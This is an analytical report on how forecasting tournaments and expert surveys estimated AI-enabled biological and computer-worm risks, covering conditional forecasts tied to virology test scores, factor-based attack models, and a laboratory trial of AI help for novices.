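The organisers kept four questions out of the main tournament. These were about how likely an engineered or natural pathogen was to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. Bridget Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers feared discussion and written reasons might generate information hazards. Participants instead answered these questions without giving reasons, in surveys before and after the tournament.

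The main tournament still included 14 questions on biological risk. Teams debated how many attacks with biological weapons would kill more than 1,000 or 100,000 people, how often pathogens would escape from laboratories, and which countries other people would suspect of having weapons programmes. They also debated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people.

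The organisers had therefore set the cutoff by number of deaths, which limited the information it could protect. A team arguing about 80 million deaths has to consider much the same things as one arguing about 800 million, such as how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and whether anyone would use it. The arguments Williams published on these points are general and would teach an attacker little. The cutoff did mean that teams did not have to compile their best case for a high probability of extinction, which the shared pages would otherwise have required.

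The medians for all six questions about the deadliest pathogens were:

| Outcome | Debated? | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | Yes | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | No | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | No | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | Yes | 3.63% | 8.14% |
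| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | No | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | No | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The two groups disagreed most about extinction from an engineered pathogen, for which the experts' median was 100 times the superforecasters'. For catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, it was less than four times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, roughly, that the superforecasters expected about one such catastrophe in 80 to end in extinction, and the experts one in three. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a pandemic that had already killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. The experts may have had a particular mechanism in mind, or only a general sense of dread. Readers could have learned which from the experts' reasons, but the organisers wanted a mechanism written down least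 of all.

A debate might not have brought the groups closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. But a debate can explain a disagreement without settling it, and readers of the withheld forecasts have no such explanation.

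Participants could revise their answers to the withheld questions only once, in the second survey. The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly, so the groups ended further apart than they began. The debates on related questions may have changed the superforecasters' minds, but they gave no reasons in either survey, so nobody can say which argument persuaded them.

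The expert data in the comparison are also weak. Only seven of the 14 biological risk experts completed the second survey, so their median was one person's answer. Williams found the same changes among people who answered both surveys, which means dropouts did not cause them. But eight of the original 14 were graduate students, and the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, whose members may worry more than other biosecurity specialists.

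The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was zero attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or by anyone else. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others, yet they thought an engineered catastrophe less likely than the experts did. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the two kinds of question, or that they were thinking of a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. The experts may also have expected the danger to come after 2050, since the extinction forecasts run to 2100. A one-sentence explanation from each expert, sent to a single trusted reader, might have shown which of these was right without any debate.

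*The Returns to Science* treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of future biological catastrophes, partly because the forecasters had been exposed to relevant expertise. They were exposed to it directly on the questions they debated, but only indirectly on the withheld questions.

The outcomes known so far do not show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 resolved questions, some about biological weapons, out of 172. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the institute, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on these 38 questions. All 38 were short-term, and accuracy on them may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

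### A test score as the condition

The tournament had asked for overall forecasts, so each participant had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Williams proposed asking instead for forecasts that assume particular policies. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025 with Williams as first author, did this and added assumptions about what AI systems could do. Her co-authors included Righetti, whose own model of bioterrorism drew on advice from many of the same specialists.

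The 46 experts included heads and faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Together with 22 superforecasters, they estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The outcome was defined without naming a pathogen, attacker or method. The forecasters then considered 13 scenarios about the capabilities of language models, some of which assumed that a model had achieved a certain test result by early 2026.

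One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write its 322 multiple-choice questions, which focus on practical laboratory work. The questions ask what has gone wrong in a complicated experiment and often include images. The developers tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

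The survey asked forecasters to assume that an AI system had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test, rather than asking them to interpret a percentage. Forecasters can understand this without seeing the questions, because they can infer what kind of help the system could give from the test's subject, and how good that help would be from the comparison with the team. They then have to judge how many potential attackers fail for lack of such advice, and how many of those would still fail for other reasons even with it.

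SaferAI's experts could read the hacking puzzles themselves, but when a test is restricted, forecasters have to rely on what the developers say about the questions.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider this test much more informative than two other widely used tests because it covers practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down. They think a low score is good evidence of little added risk but a high score is ambiguous. No multiple-choice test measures manual skill, and this one does not show whether an attacker could get into a well-equipped laboratory.

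They also give an example of secrecy that makes a result impossible to interpret. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who used only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether anyone could reach the threshold. Forecasters in a survey that used this threshold as a condition would not have been able to tell either. Publishing the range would probably not have helped an attacker. Organisers using a restricted test should therefore at least disclose its scale, its format and who set the human standard.

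Only people who can read a test's questions can check the developers' description of them. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe three newer SecureBio tests as non-public and say that the organisation licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies. They do not specify who may read the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. Donoughe, SecureBio's director of AI, also co-wrote the forecasting study, so the study's organisers had a colleague with inside knowledge of the test. Pannu (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives, whose members are unlikely to have read the questions, that some language models now outperform expert virologists on the test.

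The study's public summary names tests, policies and one virus, influenza, but omits the forecasters' written reasons. It does not describe how the organisers screened the questions or written reasons for hazardous information, so other organisers could not copy their precautions from the summary alone.

### The estimates

The median expert's forecasts for 2028 were:

| Assumption | Risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
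|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Oddly, the test result raised the median more than the influenza scenario did. Answering questions about virology adds to the risk mainly by helping people make viruses, and in the influenza scenario half of non-experts can already make one. The experts may have reasoned that a system as good as a top team of virologists could help with many viruses, not just influenza. They may also have assumed that such a system would be more capable in other ways. If so, the 1.5% was partly a forecast about abilities the test does not measure.

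The safeguards in the last row were more specific than those in the MIT and Queensland survey. Developers would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them. They would also have to take measures against jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and RNA to check their customers and look for suspicious requests. Experts still had to judge how well these measures would work.

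In the median forecasts, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds, or almost 90%. This probably overstates how well they offset the effect of AI, because screening would also reduce the risk from people who had no help from AI. A fairer comparison would compare the 0.4% with a forecast that assumes screening but no improvement in AI, which would probably be below 0.3%.

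The charts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* show a 95% confidence interval around each median. As in the MIT and Queensland survey, these intervals do not show how much the experts disagreed. In a later survey, the institute published quartiles, which do show this, for a very similar question.

### The error about timing

The organisers also asked when AI systems would reach the capabilities in the scenarios. Most experts expected this between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent did not expect an AI system to match the best virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 with the teams and found that it had reached their level by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the median forecast. By then, AI systems could probably also perform strongly on long written questions about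 creating biological threats, another of the capabilities in the scenarios.

In published results, o3 answered 43.8% of the test correctly and outscored 94% of the individual virologists on questions from their own specialities. A comparison with teams was still necessary because a team can combine its members' knowledge and may do much better than any of them alone.

Some of the error may have come from misjudging existing AI models. The test's developers say that public models had overtaken expert virologists many months before they could confirm it. Forecasters who did not know how well current models performed would have started from the wrong baseline, however well they understood the pace of progress. Organisers could reduce this kind of error by testing current models first and giving every forecaster the scores. Alternatively, they could withhold the scores and ask forecasters to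 estimate them as seed questions.

The mistake about timing affects the other forecasts. A forecast for 2028 with no assumptions has to average over futures in which AI matches the virologists and futures in which it does not. Suppose an expert's probability that it will is *p*, and the risk without it is *r*:

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

For an expert who gave both medians, *p* can be at most 20%, because *r* cannot be negative. If *p* is 10%, *r* is about 0.17%. An expert who later learned that the condition had already been true should, on these figures alone, have raised the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

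But whether 1.5% is the right figure depends on why the experts were wrong. They may have understood the test and underestimated AI, in which case their conditional forecast still applies. Or they may have thought the test was harder than it was and imagined that any system passing it would be far more capable than o3, in which case the 1.5% applies to a more dangerous system than the one that met the condition. The medians alone don't show which explanation is right. Reading some of the questions might have kept experts from overestimating the test's difficulty, so restricting access to a test could make conditional forecasts less accurate.

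### A second panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question, in connection with a laboratory trial of AI assistance. The question was again about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, but the outcome now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people. The question covered accidents as well as attacks.

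The median was again 0.3%. It might have been well above that if the panel had reasoned as the first panel's conditional forecast implies, because the institute had by then published o3's result and the new question covered more kinds of outbreak. Some members may not have known about the result, and others may have thought it less important than the first panel had. The two panels had different members, so the medians cannot show how any individual's opinion changed.

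A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% (one in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. A government that accepted the higher figure would expect such an outbreak about once a century if the risk stayed the same, but it might reasonably leave the problem to its existing health agencies if it accepted the lower one.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after learning that AI had helped novices in the trial less than most had expected. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates under assumptions about future trials moved much closer together. They had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

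## GovAI's worm and bioterrorism studies: estimating in parts or as a whole

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels for the total risk of an epidemic, while SaferAI asked for the separate factors of an attack. In two studies from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, respondents estimated both the factors and the overall risk, which allows a rough test of whether splitting a risk helps. Righetti's 2025 study covered bioterrorism. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covered programs that spread from one computer to the next without the attacker having to break into each.

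### Two ways of splitting a risk

Halstead and Righetti considered only worms that destroy or lock data on large numbers of computers, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They sorted attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and used three factors:

- **Capability:** the probability that an attacker in the class could launch such a worm within a year.
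- **Willingness:** the probability that at least one attacker in the class would launch one, if able.
- **Damage:** the economic cost of the attack.

Capability times willingness gives a probability *p* for each class. The chance that at least one class attacks is then:

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected cost of the first attack in a year. Halstead and Righetti left out later attacks because the first might prompt better defences or imitators. Respondents estimated only capability and willingness. Halstead and Righetti set the damage themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion, reasoning that it depends more on economics than on knowledge of hacking.

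Righetti modelled epidemics started by individuals or groups of up to five people. His six factors are the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would also overcome practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try, the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would follow. The first five give the annual probability of an epidemic, and all six give the expected deaths per year.

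### A capability defined by a hypothetical trial

SaferAI described an AI system by the hardest puzzle it could solve, while the GovAI studies described one by the result of an imagined experiment. Respondents to the worm survey had to assume that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to develop "elite exploits", the report's term for a rare and very powerful class of code that takes advantage of software flaws. Righetti combined the influenza trial described at the start of this report with a second condition, that judges appointed by the US national security community would rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

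A definition of this kind specifies who succeeds, how often and with how much effort, but not how the AI system helps them. This keeps technical detail out of the question and lets the same threshold apply to systems that work in different ways. Respondents also don't have to infer success at part of a real attack from success at solving a puzzle, an inference on which SaferAI's two groups disagreed.

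But somebody still has to make that inference unless a laboratory runs the trial, and few laboratories would pay moderately skilled hackers for three months' work each. This problem soon arose with the worm survey. Respondents answered in July and August 2025 and again in December 2025 and January 2026, when AI models were good at finding software flaws but weak at writing exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which came later, was much better at writing them. Halstead and Righetti do not think their threshold has been met, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They have not studied its abilities in depth, but they find it difficult to rule out that an equally capable model would meet the threshold if anyone could download it without those safeguards.

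The median expert had expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative. The experts who misjudged when AI would match a team of virologists also guessed too late. In both cases, the error makes it unclear how powerful a system respondents had in mind when they made their conditional forecasts.

Respondents also have to guess what else such a system could do. Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI system that can write elite exploits could probably help with the rest of a worm too. Righetti made his own guesses of this kind explicit. When he raised the success rate of science graduates, he also doubled the success rate of trained biologists. He doubled the share of graduates who would try as well, because he expected better odds to attract more attempts.

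### Where the respondents disagreed

For the worm survey, Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in the first wave, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts in the second. These are the second wave's median estimates for a single year without further progress in AI, alongside the authors' own:

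| Attacker | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: super-forecasters | Can develop exploit: authors | Can develop exploit: experts | Can develop exploit: super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lone professional | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Team of 10 | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| Mid-level state | 4% | 57% | 18% | 33% | 27% | 70% |
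| Leading state | 3% | 35% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Respondents separately estimated the probability that an attacker who already had the exploit could build the rest of the worm. The superforecasters' medians were 50% for a team of ten, 95% for a mid-level state and 99% for a leading state. Multiplying the three probabilities for each class of attacker gives about 11%, 12% and 5% for these three classes, and almost nothing for the other two. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.89 × 0.88 × 0.95, or about 26%. The same calculation gives 38% with the experts' medians and 4% with the authors'.

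These products are rough, because each median may come from a different person, but they show where the disagreement lies, which a single figure for the whole risk would not. The experts and the authors both attribute most of the baseline risk to leading states and agree that those states are capable. They disagree about whether any of those states would do it, at 35% against 3%. The superforecasters worry more about criminal teams and mid-level states.

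Several respondents thought that safeguards on AI models would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and that sophisticated ones could probably get around them. A government that agrees with the experts that today's risk comes mainly from sophisticated attackers would therefore expect less from such safeguards than one that thinks the danger comes from amateurs.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that their own estimates broadly agree with those of the median expert and the median superforecaster on the order of magnitude of the risk. Estimates that agree to this extent can still differ ninefold, as 4% and 38% do. Some of the agreement comes from the method. All three sets of results use Halstead and Righetti's figures for damage, and the two moved several of their own capability estimates towards the survey's answers where they had little other evidence. Some experts had also commented on drafts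 of the report.

The bioterrorism study shows a similar pattern, with medians that agree and individuals who do not. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates, with these results (90% intervals in brackets):

| | Baseline | With both AI capabilities, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic: Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
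| Annual probability of an epidemic: reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year: Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year: reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers' combined intervals run from the median of their 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles, so they hide disagreement, as the averaged bounds in the IDEA protocol do. For some factors, one reviewer's whole 90% interval lay above another's, so at least one of them must have been overconfident or the two must have understood the question differently.

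The reviewers had also read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses. They may have agreed with him because he persuaded them or because they started from his numbers. Respondents to the worm survey avoided this problem because they received a 16-page summary without the authors' estimates. Halstead and Righetti now think they should have shared the full report, because they could not tell why respondents disagreed with them. Organisers could get independent estimates and still learn why respondents disagree by collecting one estimate before showing anyone the authors' figures and another afterwards.

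### How errors multiply

Suppose an expert can estimate each of six factors to within a factor of three of its true value, nine times out of ten. If the errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates will partly cancel. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product will be within a factor of 3^√6, or about 15, of its true value nine times out of ten. If all six estimates were too high by a factor of three, the product would be 3⁶, or 729, times too high.

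Splitting an estimate into factors therefore improves accuracy only if the expert knows the factors much better than the whole. In this example, an expert who could estimate the total to within a factor of ten would be more accurate doing that than splitting it. If the factor estimates share a bias, such as a tendency to overestimate attackers' competence, their errors cancel much less.

Righetti's reviewers were less certain about estimates that combined more factors. The range between their median 5th and 95th percentiles spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of potential attackers, two for the annual probability of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

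The factors can also depend on each other. In Righetti's model, expected deaths are below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who attempt an attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. If AI makes attacks easier and more people attempt them as a result, an analyst who changes only the success rate will greatly underestimate the effect.

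The worm model contains a different error, because Halstead and Righetti assumed that all attackers in a class are equally capable. That assumption fits badly with a trial in which a quarter of them succeed. Suppose ten lone professionals want to release a worm and each has a 25% chance of being able to develop the exploit. Ignoring the other steps, the chance that at least one of them can develop it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The model's formula gives 25%, because it multiplies one person's chance of being able to develop the exploit by the chance that somebody is willing (here 100%). Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better. Their respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals, so leaving out this factor could make a large difference.

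A model can also leave out whole routes to harm. Expert reviewers named three other kinds of worm that might do comparable damage without elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti excluded them to keep the study narrow, but acknowledged that AI might make some of them possible sooner. The model's total therefore understates the risk from worms, even if every factor in it is accurate.

### Asking for the whole

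A respondent who answers a direct question can account for all of these things. In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti asked for the probability of at least one data-damaging worm attack in 2026 that caused $10 billion or more. Assuming that elite exploits had become accessible and that developers released the AI models openly without safeguards, the median expert answered 41%, about 3.5 times the experts' baseline, and the median superforecaster answered 15%, three times the superforecasters' baseline. Median expected damage from all such attacks during the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

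The baselines work out at about 12% for experts and 5% for superforecasters. Since 2009, two data-damaging worm attacks have cost at least $1 billion, both in 2017, and only NotPetya reached about $10 billion. One attack of that size in 17 years is a rate of about 6% a year, which is close to the direct answers. The products of the factors fit this history less well. An annual chance of 38% would imply attacks in six or seven of the 17 years, and 26% would imply attacks in four or five, but only one year had any.

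This slightly favours asking directly. Respondents knew about both attacks from the summary and may have started from the historical rate, in which case their direct answers are not evidence of insight. The direct question also had a higher damage threshold and was asked in the first wave, which had twice as many experts. Conditions may also have changed since 2009. The study's own product of 4% is consistent with the record too, but the study had used past attacks to estimate willingness.

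Critics of SaferAI's attack models make a more general case for asking experts directly about the total. They argue that simply multiplying factors often omits the most important influences on the total, such as criminals attacking more often when attacks are profitable and companies spending more on defence when losses mount. Experts can allow for these reactions when they estimate the damage as a whole. The critics also object to treating agreement on narrow questions as a strength. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the factors, and an organiser who reports only the model's result hides that disagreement.

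SaferAI's researchers accept that their models leave out such reactions. They reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different attack, as may have happened in the MIT and Queensland survey. A broad question can specify the outcome precisely, as the worm survey did with its $10 billion threshold, but each respondent still decides how that outcome would come about.

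There is some experimental evidence for each side. Halstead and Righetti cite Gomilsek and colleagues (2024) for the finding that splitting an estimate into parts sometimes makes it more accurate. They also cite work, including Green and Armstrong (2015), suggesting that simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are sparse. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of splitting, but their results may not apply to models of attacks. Together, these studies support using a few factors that experts know something about, and give no reason to think that a model with 50 estimates will be more accurate than one with five.

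Neither GovAI study was designed to settle whether experts should estimate in parts or as a whole. Righetti showed reviewers the estimate that their factors implied and then asked for an "all things considered" estimate. Several reviewers changed the figure, mostly by small amounts. Because they had already seen the implied figure, their final answers do not show what they would have said without the model. Organisers could compare the two methods by randomly assigning experts to estimate an outcome that will soon be known, either in parts or as a whole.

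Asking experts for both the individual factors and a direct overall estimate is still useful when nobody can check the answer. If an expert's factors imply 0.1% but their direct estimate is 2%, the organiser can ask whether they made an arithmetic error, think the model omits something, or didn't think hard about one of the answers. Righetti did some of this by alerting participants to clear errors and inconsistencies before they finalised their answers.

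### What a factor discloses

Organisers can ask about a factor without describing the work behind it. For example, an expert can estimate the probability that a team of ten experienced criminals could develop an elite exploit within a year without writing down how the team would do it. Questions about willingness need even less technical detail, because they concern motives and the fear of punishment.

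The answers can reveal more than the questions. Halstead and Righetti's main technical conclusion is that developing the exploit is much harder than the rest of the work, and an attacker could use this to decide where to concentrate. Attackers probably knew it already, since brokers openly offer millions of dollars for such exploits, but AI developers learn which specific capability to test for and restrict. Publishing was therefore reasonable by the standard of Lewis and colleagues, who ask which side gains more from a disclosure.

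Choosing whether to estimate in parts or as a whole is harder in biology. Righetti says less about the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic than about his other factors, because speculating about which viruses could cause one would be hazardous. He offers further details to some decision-makers on request. He multiplied three component probabilities of roughly 40%, 50% and 80%, which gives 16%, and relied heavily on private conversations with experts to reach his final estimate of about 20%, with an interval from 10% to 40%.

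Readers therefore have the least evidence about a factor on which experts were sharply divided. In an earlier survey, answers to a related question clustered near opposite ends of the scale. Righetti gave that survey little weight, partly because some participants seemed to have misunderstood the question. The factor matters as much as any other in the model. If the true chance is 5%, his estimate with AI assistance falls from 1.0% a year to about 0.25%.

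He published an interactive version of the model, so readers who doubt the 20% can enter their own figure and see the effect without learning which viruses he had in mind. Organisers could also ask a few vetted specialists to estimate such a factor and a wider panel to estimate the others. They would still have to decide how finely to divide the technical factors, since separate success rates for each stage of the laboratory work would help attackers as well as developers.

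## Testing forecasters against a laboratory trial

Respondents to GovAI's surveys had to imagine a trial of AI assistance. In the summer of 2025, Righetti helped run a real one with Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. The trial tested whether novices did better at laboratory work with language models than with the internet alone. In August, before anyone knew the result, Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial, and the institute asked 77 people to predict the result. This gave the institute a rare chance to score forecasts on a subject so close to misuse.

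### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests.

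Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. Growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus were the three core tasks, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them. No earlier trial of this kind had been as large. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and lists two earlier laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants.

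Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. The table compares the rates they assumed when choosing the size of the trial with the actual rates, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives for each task:

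| Task | Internet: assumed | Internet: actual | AI: assumed | AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were nearly right about how often people with only the internet would succeed at growing cells, but they overestimated that group's success at the other two tasks more than threefold. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

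AI may have helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, counting a warm-up and an extra task. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 stages of the work, and more of the AI group completed the stage in 21 of them. In an unplanned pooled analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Superforecasters, virologists and the result

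The 77 forecasters were the 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists of the Forecasting Research Institute's second panel on biological risk. Their median predictions for completing all three core tasks were:

| | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

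The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

All three groups overestimated the novices' success rate, especially for those with AI. The superforecasters came closest. They predicted that 8% of novices without AI would succeed, and 5 of 76 did. That result gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 14% for the true success rate, so chance could explain the small error. They predicted 16% for novices with AI, but only 4 of 77 succeeded. The interval there is about 2% to 13%, so chance is a poor explanation for the error.

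The virologists' biggest mistake was about how well novices would do without AI. The ratio of each group's median forecasts with and without AI suggests that the virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, and the superforecasters expected it to double. This ratio is a crude measure, because the two medians may come from different people. The trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 is closer to the virologists' figure, but the trial was too small to rule out either. The superforecasters seem to have done better because they had a more realistic idea of what beginners can do in a laboratory, and the trial provides little evidence that they were better at judging uplift.

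The differences between the groups are also not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The institute used t-tests, which give the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had the same average. For virologists compared with everyone else, this probability was 0.065 for predictions about the AI group and 0.179 for predictions about the internet group. For superforecasters compared with both kinds of expert, it was 0.239 and 0.727. A few extreme answers can change a small group's average a lot while barely changing its median, which may be why the probability was as high as 0.727 even though the medians were 8% and 20%.

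The institute also drew random samples from its respondents to see how often the groups kept the same order. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists had the highest. The institute treats this order as robust, but that is too strong because up to a quarter of the samples did not reproduce it.

### Scoring a range of answers

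To rank individual forecasters, the institute scored their answers to 12 questions about the trial. It used a scoring rule for quantile forecasts, such as the medians and percentiles that experts give in Cooke's model. The institute calls this measure an s-score and says only that it rewards accurate and informative predictions.

The best-known rule of this kind is the quantile score, also called pinball loss. If a forecaster gives the value *q* for probability level α, and the truth turns out to be *x*, then:

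penalty = α × (*x* − *q*) if *x* is at or above *q*

penalty = (1 − α) × (*q* − *x*) if *x* is below *q*

The penalty for a 75th-percentile forecast is 0.75 for each point the true value is above it and 0.25 for each point the true value is below it. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their honest 75th percentile, the value they think the truth is three times as likely to fall below as above.

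Suppose three forecasters had predicted the AI group's success rate, which was 5.2%:

| Forecaster | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8% | 16% | 4.4 |
| B | 1% | 8% | 50% | 13.7 |
| C | 25% | 40% | 60% | 46.0 |

A and B have the same median, but B's penalty is three times as high because its range is so wide. C's range is narrower than B's, but all of it is far from the truth.

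The top fifth of the institute's ranking consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group membership, a random choice of 15 people from the 77 would leave out all the virologists only about 1.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the t-tests, but it depends partly on the cut-off, which the institute calls arbitrary. The questions also overlap because they concern a single trial, so someone who thought the work too hard for beginners could do well on most of them for that reason alone.

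Specialists may find it difficult to remember how hard their work was when they were starting out. The forecasters may also have shared a more general tendency to overestimate effects. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Della Vigna and Vivalt in which forecasters, on average, overestimated the effects of treatments in social science. Neither explanation means that superforecasters will usually be more accurate than experts, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament they were no more accurate overall on questions that resolved by mid-2025.

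Experts have both underestimated and overestimated what AI makes possible. In the institute's 2025 survey of biological risk, they expected AI to take years longer than it did to match a team of virologists on a written test. In forecasting this trial, they overestimated how well novices would do laboratory work with AI. An organiser who had adjusted experts' forecasts of AI upwards because of the written test would have made their forecasts of this trial worse.

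### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3% for the whole panel and 0.18% for the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. Those 15 still disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 0.01% or less, and another quarter gave 0.725% or more. Using the trial as a set of seed questions would therefore have identified people who understood novices' laboratory skills, but those people would still have disagreed about the probability of such an outbreak.

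When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% for the whole group and from 0.18% to 0.10% for the 15 best predictors.

The institute asked what forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, had various results. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill, the median outbreak risk was 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did. These three medians lie close to a straight line:

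outbreak risk in % = 0.2 + 0.02 × success rate in %

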